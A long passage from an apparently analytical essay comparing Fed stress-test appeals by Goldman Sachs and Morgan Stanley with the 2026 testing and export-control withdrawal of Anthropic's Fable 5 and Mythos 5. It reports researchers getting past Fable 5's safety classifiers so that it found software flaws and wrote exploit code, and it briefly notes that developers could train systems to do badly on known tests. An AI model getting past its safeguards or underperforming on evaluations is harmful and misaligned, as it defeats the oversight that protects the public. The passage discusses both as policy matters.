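The other two arguments concerned the supervisory models, and the Fed rejected both. Goldman Sachs claimed that the revenue equations gave too much weight to recent quarters. The Fed replied that this weighting helps the equations respond to changes in a bank's business. Goldman Sachs also argued that growth in a bank's total assets is a poor predictor of growth in its expenses. The Fed answered that expenses and total assets are positively related at an aggregate level. That may only mean that large banks spend more than small ones, which doesn't show that one bank's expenses rise when its assets grow. The comparison of pooled and within-bank slopes showed the same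 distinction for late loans.

Even so, the Fed told its staff to look for possible weaknesses in these equations and to propose changes to the reporting forms so that it could collect data on such one-time costs. It also agreed to start showing every bank its projected CET1 ratio for all nine quarters, because Goldman Sachs had complained that it could not see the path of its own losses. After the decision, Goldman Sachs (2024) called for "a more transparent process."

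### Morgan Stanley in 2025

Morgan Stanley became the second bank to succeed in a challenge (Hill, 2025, *Morgan Stanley Gets Fed Capital Buffer Break After Review*). The Fed accepted two of the bank's 14 arguments and reduced its capital buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent.

One challenge from Morgan Stanley concerned loans that it carries at market value. The Fed's projected losses on these loans and similar assets seemed impossibly large to the bank. As the bank understood the supervisory model, the losses implied that the extra yield investors demand on risky debt would rise by nearly ten times as much as in any quarter on record. The Fed agreed that the losses came disproportionately early in the projection, because of its assumptions and the unusual makeup of the portfolio. It therefore lowered its assumptions about loss given default and about how much borrowers would draw from their unused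 credit lines, using historical data from Morgan Stanley and from large banks in general. In its public announcement, the Federal Reserve (2025) called the original estimate "too conservative."

Morgan Stanley's other successful argument concerned the default of its largest trading partner. The Fed assumes that a bank recovers 10 percent of what the partner owes, so the bank loses $900 million on a $1 billion exposure. Morgan Stanley asked for a higher recovery rate. The Fed kept the 10 percent but removed the partner from the calculation and used the next largest one. It decided that the partner was similar to those it already excludes, which are seven governments, including the United States and Japan, and certain international institutions and clearinghouses. The published letter does not name the partner.

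The Fed rejected the rest. Several of these arguments were about real differences between Morgan Stanley and other banks:

| Morgan Stanley's argument | The Fed's answer |
|---|---|
| Its financial advisers' pay falls automatically when revenue falls | The equation uses many banks' pay data and does not account for one bank's plans, but the Fed is phasing in an adjustment for commissions |
| Its operational losses depend on its business and controls, not its total assets | The supervisory model works at the industry level and is not meant to capture either explicitly |
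| The Fed counts some trading losses twice, once in the market shock and once in revenue | Some overlap is possible, but the market shock is meant to be an addition to the recession |
| Fees from managing wealth are steadier than fees from investment banking | The investment banking equation worked as intended |
| Much of its debt has a floating rate, so its interest costs would fall in the scenario | The interest expense equations worked as intended |

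Two other arguments concerned Morgan Stanley's competitors. The bank said that the Fed had taken private equity investments out of the market shock but left in the hedges on them, which gave some banks gains without the matching losses. It also said that the Fed had created "winners and losers" by publishing the market shock when it already had the banks' trading data. The Fed replied that Morgan Stanley had not claimed that either point affected its own buffer, and it also found no error. A reconsideration request therefore gives a bank no way to correct a mistake that makes a competitor's requirement too low.

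Morgan Stanley already met its capital requirement before the Federal Reserve lowered the bank's buffer. Morgan Stanley (2025) reported a CET1 ratio of 15.0 percent, compared with a new total requirement of 11.8 percent. The reduction widened its margin over the requirement from 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points, which gave it more room to pay shareholders or expand.

### Corrections and exceptions

The Goldman Sachs decision is easy to reconcile with equal treatment. The Fed changed the bank's input data but kept the same equation and parameters, and it noted that the change would match its treatment of similar one-time costs. The decision about Morgan Stanley's trading partner is also consistent with equal treatment if the Fed excludes the same kind of partner for every bank, but the public cannot check this because the Fed withheld the partner's name.

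The change to Morgan Stanley's loans is harder to reconcile with the principle and was, in practice, an exception to it. The Fed altered the parameters for one bank's portfolio using that bank's own history, yet in the same letter it repeated its policy of not adjusting projections for individual firms. Equal treatment would have required the Fed to apply the new assumptions to any other bank with the same loans, but in the letter the Fed mentioned an adjustment only for Morgan Stanley.

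The Fed described the change as a repair, having found that the supervisory model "did not function correctly" for this portfolio. But Morgan Stanley had made a similar complaint about operational losses, for which the Fed projected industry losses of 0.88 percent of assets and the bank said its actual ratio was different. In that case, the Fed answered that the model was not meant to reflect each bank's business. The Fed may have treated the two complaints differently because the projected loan losses looked implausible next to decades of market prices, whereas low operational losses in normal years are little guide to losses in a crisis. With only two successful requests, it is hard to know which complaints the Fed will accept.

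Citizens' argument was rejected, but the Fed's later adjustment to its credit card projections covers agreements like those the bank had described. A bank can lose its case and still help change the common equations, although it may have to meet the old requirement for years.

### The lawsuit over public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions, generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The law does not require this procedure, called notice and comment, for a general statement of policy or for applying an existing rule to a particular firm. The Fed used notice and comment for the rule that created the stress capital buffer, but not for the supervisory models or the yearly scenarios.

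On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would soon seek comment on major changes to the stress test. The announcement's title, as given in Federal Reserve (2025), refers to an "evolving legal landscape" and to changes in administrative law. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, which made it riskier for an agency to defend an old practice in court. On December 24, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Fed anyway. They still had reason to sue because the announcement left the Fed free to decide what to propose and when.

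The central legal question is whether the supervisory models are rules. Banks argue that they are, because the models help determine a binding requirement. If the Fed changes its estimate of how often companies default, a bank's legal requirement can rise even though no published rule has changed.

The Fed's old practice can be defended on the grounds that the public had already commented on the 2020 rule that created the buffer, and that the supervisory models only apply that rule to each bank's data. Congress also gave the Fed broad power over capital. In both of its letters on successful appeals, the Fed cites its authority to set capital requirements as it "deems necessary or appropriate." But broad power to set a requirement does not by itself determine what procedure an agency must follow in setting it.

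The secrecy also raised a question of due process, meaning a fair chance to contest a government decision. Morgan Stanley had to infer from the size of its projected losses what the Fed might have assumed about bond markets. Before 2024, a bank could not see its projected capital ratio for every quarter. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Barr objected in his September 2025 speech that critics overlook how much the Fed already disclosed. The Fed had published long descriptions of its methods, but a bank could not use them to reproduce its own result.

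Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with the banks about the procedure. She regretted that the Fed had acted only "after a lawsuit became inevitable," as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. New rules later gave the banks much of what they had sued for.

### The 2025 proposals and the frozen buffers

On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its supervisory models, its method of designing scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. It also proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. The Fed would have to respond to substantive comments before putting a material change into effect, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. To make time for this, it proposed to use banks' data from September 30 instead of the end of the year, which means the test would start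 from portfolios that were three months older.

The comment period was still open in February 2026, when the Fed voted to freeze the existing buffers. Under the Federal Reserve's *Extension of deadlines to provide Morgan Stanley with notice* (2026), Morgan Stanley keeps its 4.3 percent buffer until October 2027, so an exception made for one test will apply for two years. The Fed reserved the right to act sooner if the economy or the bank's condition changed.

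Barr dissented from the freeze, calling it an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the Fed would leave requirements at outdated levels even though new results were coming (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). He dissented separately on the 2026 scenarios because the Fed had made several changes to its supervisory models that reduced the test's severity without making others that would have kept it realistic.

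Barr was right that the freeze separated the buffers from the banks' current risks. But the freeze did not necessarily favor the banks. The combined CET1 ratio fell by less in the 2026 test than in 2025, so some banks probably kept higher buffers than the new results would have given them. The Fed froze the buffers because it had opened all its models to comment at once, which was unusual, so the freeze does not show that the Fed will have to do the same whenever it revises an equation.

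The banks used the consultation to argue about the details of the proposals. Fed staff met with Goldman Sachs to discuss the proposals on May 27, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed's participants included Francisco Covas, who had criticized the supervisory models on the banks' behalf two years earlier. Anyone may send the Fed a comment, but few outside the large banks have the staff and data to dispute an equation.

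### The rules of September 2026

The board adopted two final rules on September 30, 2026, with only Barr voting against them. The rules were largely the same as the proposals, according to the journalist 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Bowman had announced two additions that arose from public comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

One rule requires the Fed to seek comments each year on the stress scenarios and on material changes to its supervisory models. It also updates the test's calendar and how the Fed designs scenarios. Banks with large trading businesses will now face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss.

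The second shock addresses a problem similar to the one Morgan Stanley raised about winners and losers. Suppose Bank A would lose $4 billion if interest rates rose sharply and gain $3 billion if they fell, while the opposite would happen to Bank B. With a single shock in which rates rise, Bank A loses $4 billion and Bank B appears safe. With one shock in each direction, the Fed counts a $4 billion loss at both. The second shock therefore makes it harder for a bank to avoid projected losses by luck, and it can raise projected trading losses but not lower them, compared with using either shock alone.

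Under the other final rule, the Fed will average the two most recent annual results of each bank that takes the test in consecutive years. Averaging begins in 2028 because the Fed wants to use only results from supervisory models that have gone through public comment, and the 2027 test will be the first to produce such results.

The Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Simple arithmetic shows how averaging could do this. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the change in the third year is:

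Without averaging: x₃ − x₂

With averaging: (x₃ + x₂) ÷ 2 − (x₂ + x₁) ÷ 2 = (x₃ − x₁) ÷ 2

If the results vary randomly around a stable level, x₃ is usually about as far from x₁ as it is from x₂. Averaging then cuts the typical change in half. It works differently when a bank's risk has really changed, as this example shows:

| Year | Temporary jump | Averaged | Lasting rise | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
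| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the temporary jump was an error, the bank holds one extra point of capital for two years instead of two extra points for one year, which is the same total burden but easier to plan for. If the rise is real, the bank's buffer is one point too low in the second year. Averaging also makes a reconsideration request more valuable, because an uncorrected error now affects two years' requirements.

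### A noninterest income model for different businesses

When it issued the final rules, the Fed also opened a 60-day consultation on its projections of noninterest income, which includes fees for advice, asset management and trading services. It wants these projections to reflect the different ways banks earn this income. This could help with complaints like the one Morgan Stanley made in 2025 about its wealth-management fees.

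The Fed had projected large banks' wealth-management and investment banking fees with one equation, which included economic variables and a fixed effect for each bank. The equation assumed that all large banks' fees respond to a recession in the same way. Morgan Stanley objected to this shared response, or slope, which a fixed effect cannot correct.

Two hypothetical banks each earn $10 billion a year in fees, one from managing wealth and the other from arranging mergers and share sales. In a recession, wealth-management fees fall by 15 percent and deal fees by 45 percent. A single equation might project a fall of 30 percent for both, which would understate the wealth manager's income by $1.5 billion and overstate the other bank's by the same amount. The Fed could correct both errors by estimating a separate equation for each kind of fee and applying both to every bank. Two banks with the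 same mix of fees would still get the same projection.

As with finer loan categories, each equation would be estimated from fewer observations. Such a change could also raise some requirements. In the example, the deal-making bank would need more capital, so it would have had no reason to point out the error in a reconsideration request.

### Public accountability and weaker tests

Bowman supports the reforms for the sake of legitimacy as much as accuracy. A capital requirement is a legal obligation, and she thinks the public should be able to examine how the Fed sets it. In RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025), she says regulated firms deserve clear rules and that the proposals "would promote due process." Governor Christopher Waller expected greater transparency to increase confidence in the test's fairness and help the Fed improve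 its models. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association said public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital.

The record of reconsideration requests supports part of this case. A bank that has the equations, the scenario and its own data can recalculate its result and compare it with the Fed's. Such a check might have exposed the miscalculated loss rates of 2020 sooner. Public comment also lets a bank, an academic or an advocacy group object to an error that makes requirements too low, which the reconsideration procedure does not.

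Barr thinks the changes will make the test less credible. In his 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he warned of an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort." He expected projected losses to become too low, partly because the Fed would make less conservative choices and partly because banks would learn to game the published models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the test is increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He wants the Fed to use stress tests more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr, too, would prefer a test that does not set requirements, combined with higher minimum capital, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements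 for large banks*.

The first round of comments was slow. The Fed published the supervisory models in October 2025, and the first buffers based on revised models will take effect in October 2027. A regulator that needs two years to respond to a new risk may respond too late. But the old system could also be slow. The Fed phased in over two years any model change that moved at least one bank's CET1 ratio by half a percentage point or more. And commenting on a single equation should take less time than commenting on all of them.

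The evidence that the test will become weaker is less clear. After the 2026 results, large banks announced dividends and share buybacks that exceeded the previous record, set in 2019. This fits Barr's concern, but many banks already held far more capital than the Fed required, and the 2026 test did not change their buffers. The Fed's forecast that overall requirements will stay about the same is also untested until 2027, when it will first calculate buffers with supervisory models that the banks and the public have had a chance to criticize.

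## Who tests frontier AI developers now, and how a developer can contest the result

As of December 2026, no government makes every frontier AI developer take the same test. The American and British governments test AI systems by agreement with the developers. The European Union requires developers to test their own systems, and California requires them to publish how they assess the most serious risks. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI systems three days after their release. The department published no test that the systems had failed, and Anthropic got them back through negotiation rather than an appeal.

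### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. Both choose and run their own tests, but only on systems that developers let them see, and neither can block a release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government and the British institute tested the safeguards of Fable 5, one of the two withdrawn systems, before its launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours looking for ways around the safeguards.

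Voluntary testing makes it hard to compare developers. One might give testers access to a system a month before release with the safeguards switched off, while another gives them a week with the public version. The second system could then look less capable only because the testers had less opportunity to find out what it can do. A bank, by contrast, cannot avoid a bad stress test result by refusing to send the Fed its loan data.

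On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order meant to make this cooperation routine. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI systems' ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm.

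The benchmark is the closest the United States has come to a common evaluation, because the NSA is supposed to apply one threshold to every system it assesses. But it covers only hacking, and the order attaches no penalty to a high score. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. Just Security, a legal website, argues that a compulsory permit would have needed a statute behind it, and that the order invokes none. The benchmarking process is also classified. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most researchers at the developers have no security clearance, so they may not know whether the system they are training will count as covered.

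### What the European Union and American states require

The EU's AI Act requires testing but does not prescribe a common set of tests. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic risk," which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their AI using state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

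Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to test for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers with identical results could reach opposite decisions about release, which the Fed's principle of equal treatment is meant to prevent.

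The Commission can also run its own evaluation, order a developer to restrict or recall its AI, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have more procedural protection in the EU than in the United States. The Commission must hear a developer before ruling against it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly or strictly it will use them.

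American states have focused on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new system. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act imposes similar duties from 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. By August 2026 three states had enacted laws on safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same core priorities in the state bills and in international rules, and sees them as a model for a federal law.

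| Body or law | Who chooses and runs the test | Same test for all? | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Not necessarily | No legal penalty |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies; the NSA's director sets the threshold | Yes for hacking, among systems the NSA assesses | The developer may offer early access |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Not necessarily | No legal penalty |
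| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can add its own | No | The Commission can order changes or a recall, and can fine |
| California | The developer | No | None for the result itself; fines for missing or false reports, or for breaking the developer's own framework |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer | No | Much the same as in California |

California's approach resembles a company-run stress test without the Fed's own test alongside it. Because the state has no second result to compare with the developer's, it can more easily tell whether a developer kept its promises than whether those promises were adequate.

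How much a developer needs an appeal depends on what the tester can do to it. A critical report from the British institute may embarrass a company but doesn't bind it. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, so the developer can defend itself in court before paying. None of these arrangements covered what happened to Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They use the same trained model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other AI system. It has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests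 that look like hacking. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also develops its own AI, found a way past these classifiers. According to Anthropic, their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, Anthropic needed an export license before any foreign national could use either system, whether in China, in Canada or at its own offices in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both systems for everyone.

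Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, it told Anthropic that neither system required a license any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

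### The stated grounds and the evidence

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the systems' hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis. But the regulation names particular countries, and the firm found no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

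The department also had to treat the use of an AI system over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export, and companies still relied on those opinions. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

These were grounds for authority over Anthropic, not findings about Fable 5. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. A senior official gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its release and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. If that was the real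 reason, the order concerned Anthropic's conduct after the finding, which no capability or safeguard evaluation measures, as much as what its AI system could do.

Anthropic responded with a small common evaluation, giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other AI systems. Several less capable systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese system Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. At least eight other systems, some of them much weaker, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Yet the department restricted only Anthropic's systems, which was unequal treatment by the standard the Fed applies to banks.

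The comparison is weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe. A task that every system can do does not distinguish a system that is mediocre at hacking from one that is excellent. Fable 5 shares its trained model with Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably fear that a technique that got it to do an easy task would also get it to do a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also had the best access to the system.

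In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and denied press reports that it rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the company improved them and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the order doesn't look like a response to a failed test. Kessler also said the bureau had not consulted other departments through the usual interagency review, because letters of this kind don't require it.

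Anthropic nevertheless changed its system to get it back. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to new systems, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. When Goldman Sachs challenged its buffer in 2024, the Fed either accepted each argument or explained why it rejected it. By contrast, Anthropic's settlement doesn't show whether the government was right about the flaw, so other developers can't learn from it how much protection would be enough.

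### The unpublished framework

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

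Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after June every developer knew what could happen if it turned down a government request. Kessler came close to confirming this when he was asked what would make the next developer cooperate. He told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order.

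Conner opposes the administration and suspects it of punishing Anthropic, which had been in a legal dispute with the Defense Department since February. He concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His argument that the system is compulsory doesn't depend on the motive. But "licensing" may be too generous a term, since an applicant for a license can normally read the criteria, submit evidence and get a decision. ARI described the government as holding up releases on "unspecified criteria."

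The administration completed the voluntary framework in the summer but kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in the case in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government instead supplied an index and withheld in full all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). One of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the framework rested on.

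Keeping the list of hacking tasks secret is easy to justify, because publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their AI systems to do badly on those tasks. But publishing the rules about who must submit what, how long the government may take and who decides would not help attackers. The Fed kept its equations secret for years while publishing its deadlines, its policy principles and its procedure for reconsideration.

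### How the June order compares with the Fed's procedure

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had formal rights that Anthropic lacked:

| | Fed stress test | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Policy principles since 2019, full documentation of the supervisory models since 2025 | None for how strong safeguards must be |
| Stated reasons | A published result, and a written answer to the bank's arguments | Legal grounds, without details of the danger |
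| Time before it takes effect | About three months | None |
| Time limit for deciding an appeal | 30 days, though the Fed can take longer | No fixed number of days |
| Who decides | The Fed's board, after a review by staff who don't run the supervisory models | Officials of the department that issued the order |

Under Part 756 of the general export regulations, a company harmed by an administrative action has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary for industry and security, and it can ask for the action to be suspended during the appeal. The under secretary must decide within a "reasonable time." In June 2026, the under secretary was Kessler, who worked for Lutnick, the official who had signed the letter. The Fed's board also judges challenges to its own decisions, but only after the separate staff review.

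Courts offer AI developers less help than they offer banks. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and comment and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most export control decisions from both parts of that law. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, but it usually can't win by showing that the decision was poorly reasoned. According to Mayer Brown, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the ground that officials had exceeded their powers. The department lifted the order in less than three weeks, leaving no restriction for a court to suspend.

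LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the government relied on powers never designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company," and wants Congress to fix this soon. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

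Anthropic got its systems back in 19 days, while Goldman Sachs waited 43 days for a ruling on its request and Morgan Stanley waited 74. Negotiation can be quicker than a formal appeal because neither side has to establish who was right. But it works best for a company that the government needs, and a smaller developer would have had less to offer than Anthropic. By the end of June, Anthropic had worked with federal agencies on the executive order for ten weeks and had supplied a tool that they wanted for defending critical infrastructure.

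### Slow appeals and severe risks

A bank loses little by waiting for the Fed's ruling, because its old buffer stays in force until October. But a developer whose system is off the market loses customers every day, and it has only a short time to earn money from the system before a competitor releases a better one.

Suppose a new AI system earns its developer $100 million a week more than the old one, and rivals catch up after 26 weeks. The lead is then worth $2.6 billion. A 19-day withdrawal costs about $270 million. If the appeal takes 58 days, the time from Goldman Sachs's preliminary result to the Fed's decision in 2024, the developer loses about $830 million, nearly a third of the total. Winning the appeal doesn't recover this money, and a win after 26 weeks comes too late to save any of the lead. A developer in this position will usually accept a condition it considers pointless if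 that ends the matter sooner, as Anthropic may have done with its new classifier.

An obvious remedy is to require a decision within days. Whether this is wise depends on how bad the alleged danger is. Let p be the probability that the flaw is real, H the harm it would do in each week that the system is available, and C the weekly cost of keeping the system off the market. Leaving out everything else, the government should keep the system off the market as long as:

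p × H > C

If C is $100 million and the flaw could cause $150 million of damage a week, the government should restore the system once p falls below 67 percent. A reviewer might be able to judge that in a few days. If the flaw could help someone shut down a power grid and cause $10 billion of damage a week, p has to fall below 1 percent before the government should restore the system. The reviewer would need to be more than 99 percent sure that the flaw was not real, and testers can rarely establish in a few days that something is impossible. With so little time, the reviewer would also depend heavily on tests by the developer, which knows the system best and wants it restored.

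The Fed rarely faces this problem, because wrongly lowering a bank's buffer does harm only if a recession arrives before the next test. An AI system can do damage on the day it is released. If the developer has published the trained model for anyone to download, withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies users already have. In that case, an appeal would have to take place before release.

This whole calculation depends on H, and in June there was no agreed way to estimate it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each method of bypassing safeguards on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would have scored low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison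 was right. The scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so a regulator would want to set the thresholds itself. With even a rough scale, though, a reviewer could tell whether a case can be settled in days.

The government can protect the public during an appeal without stopping all use of a model. On June 26, for example, the Commerce Department allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5. It could also have ordered Anthropic to block all hacking requests while leaving Fable 5 available for other work. Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

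American law already has a model for this in film censorship. Maryland required a state board to approve films before anyone could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that any ban before the court's decision must be brief. The case concerned free speech, and it is unclear whether a trained AI model counts as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Under the *Freedman* rule, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence within days or let the June order lapse. The judge would still have had to decide quickly about a severe risk.

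### Proposals for compulsory tests

Anthropic had called for binding rules two days before it received Lutnick's letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026), and the company proposed compulsory safety tests and fines that rise with a developer's revenue and with repeated violations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the plan with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Under Anthropic's plan, which it likens to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, the government could block or reverse the release of a system that fails, while OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything. The institute adds that most of what such a testing system would need, including defined thresholds and organizations able to do the assessments, does not exist yet.

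Despite the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic repeated on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The banks had likewise objected to the Fed's procedure, not to the existence of a test.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have gone furthest. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and based it on a longer draft law. That draft would cover a developer that had used at least 10²⁶ operations in training and had annual revenue of $50 million, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*. At $500 million, the developer would also need an audit twice a year by a private organization with a government license.

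If a verifier found a system too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The developer would then have a hearing before the ban, whereas Anthropic had to seek one afterwards. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of the bill, explains why the bill's sponsors do not simply pay CAISI to run the tests: "the tests don't exist yet." The government would set the standard, and the verifiers would work out how to measure it. Testing would be compulsory, but two developers with different verifiers might face different tests, at least at first.

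In November, Amodei (2026) called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger AI system to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

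If the government could block training, AI regulation would be more like bank stress testing. The government would have to rely on a forecast of what a system will be able to do, because the system wouldn't exist yet to be tested. A developer that disagreed could not refute the forecast by running a test, just as a bank can't refute a projected loss without a recession. It would have to challenge the forecasting method, which would require access to that method.

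In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to see whether financial firms could cope with a market shock caused by AI. These would test the firms, not the AI systems they use. A standard test of the systems could save work, since many banks buy from the same few developers. But each bank connects a system to its own data and gives it its own instructions, so a good result for the version the developer sells would not guarantee that the system behaves well inside a particular bank.

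### The objection of regulatory capture

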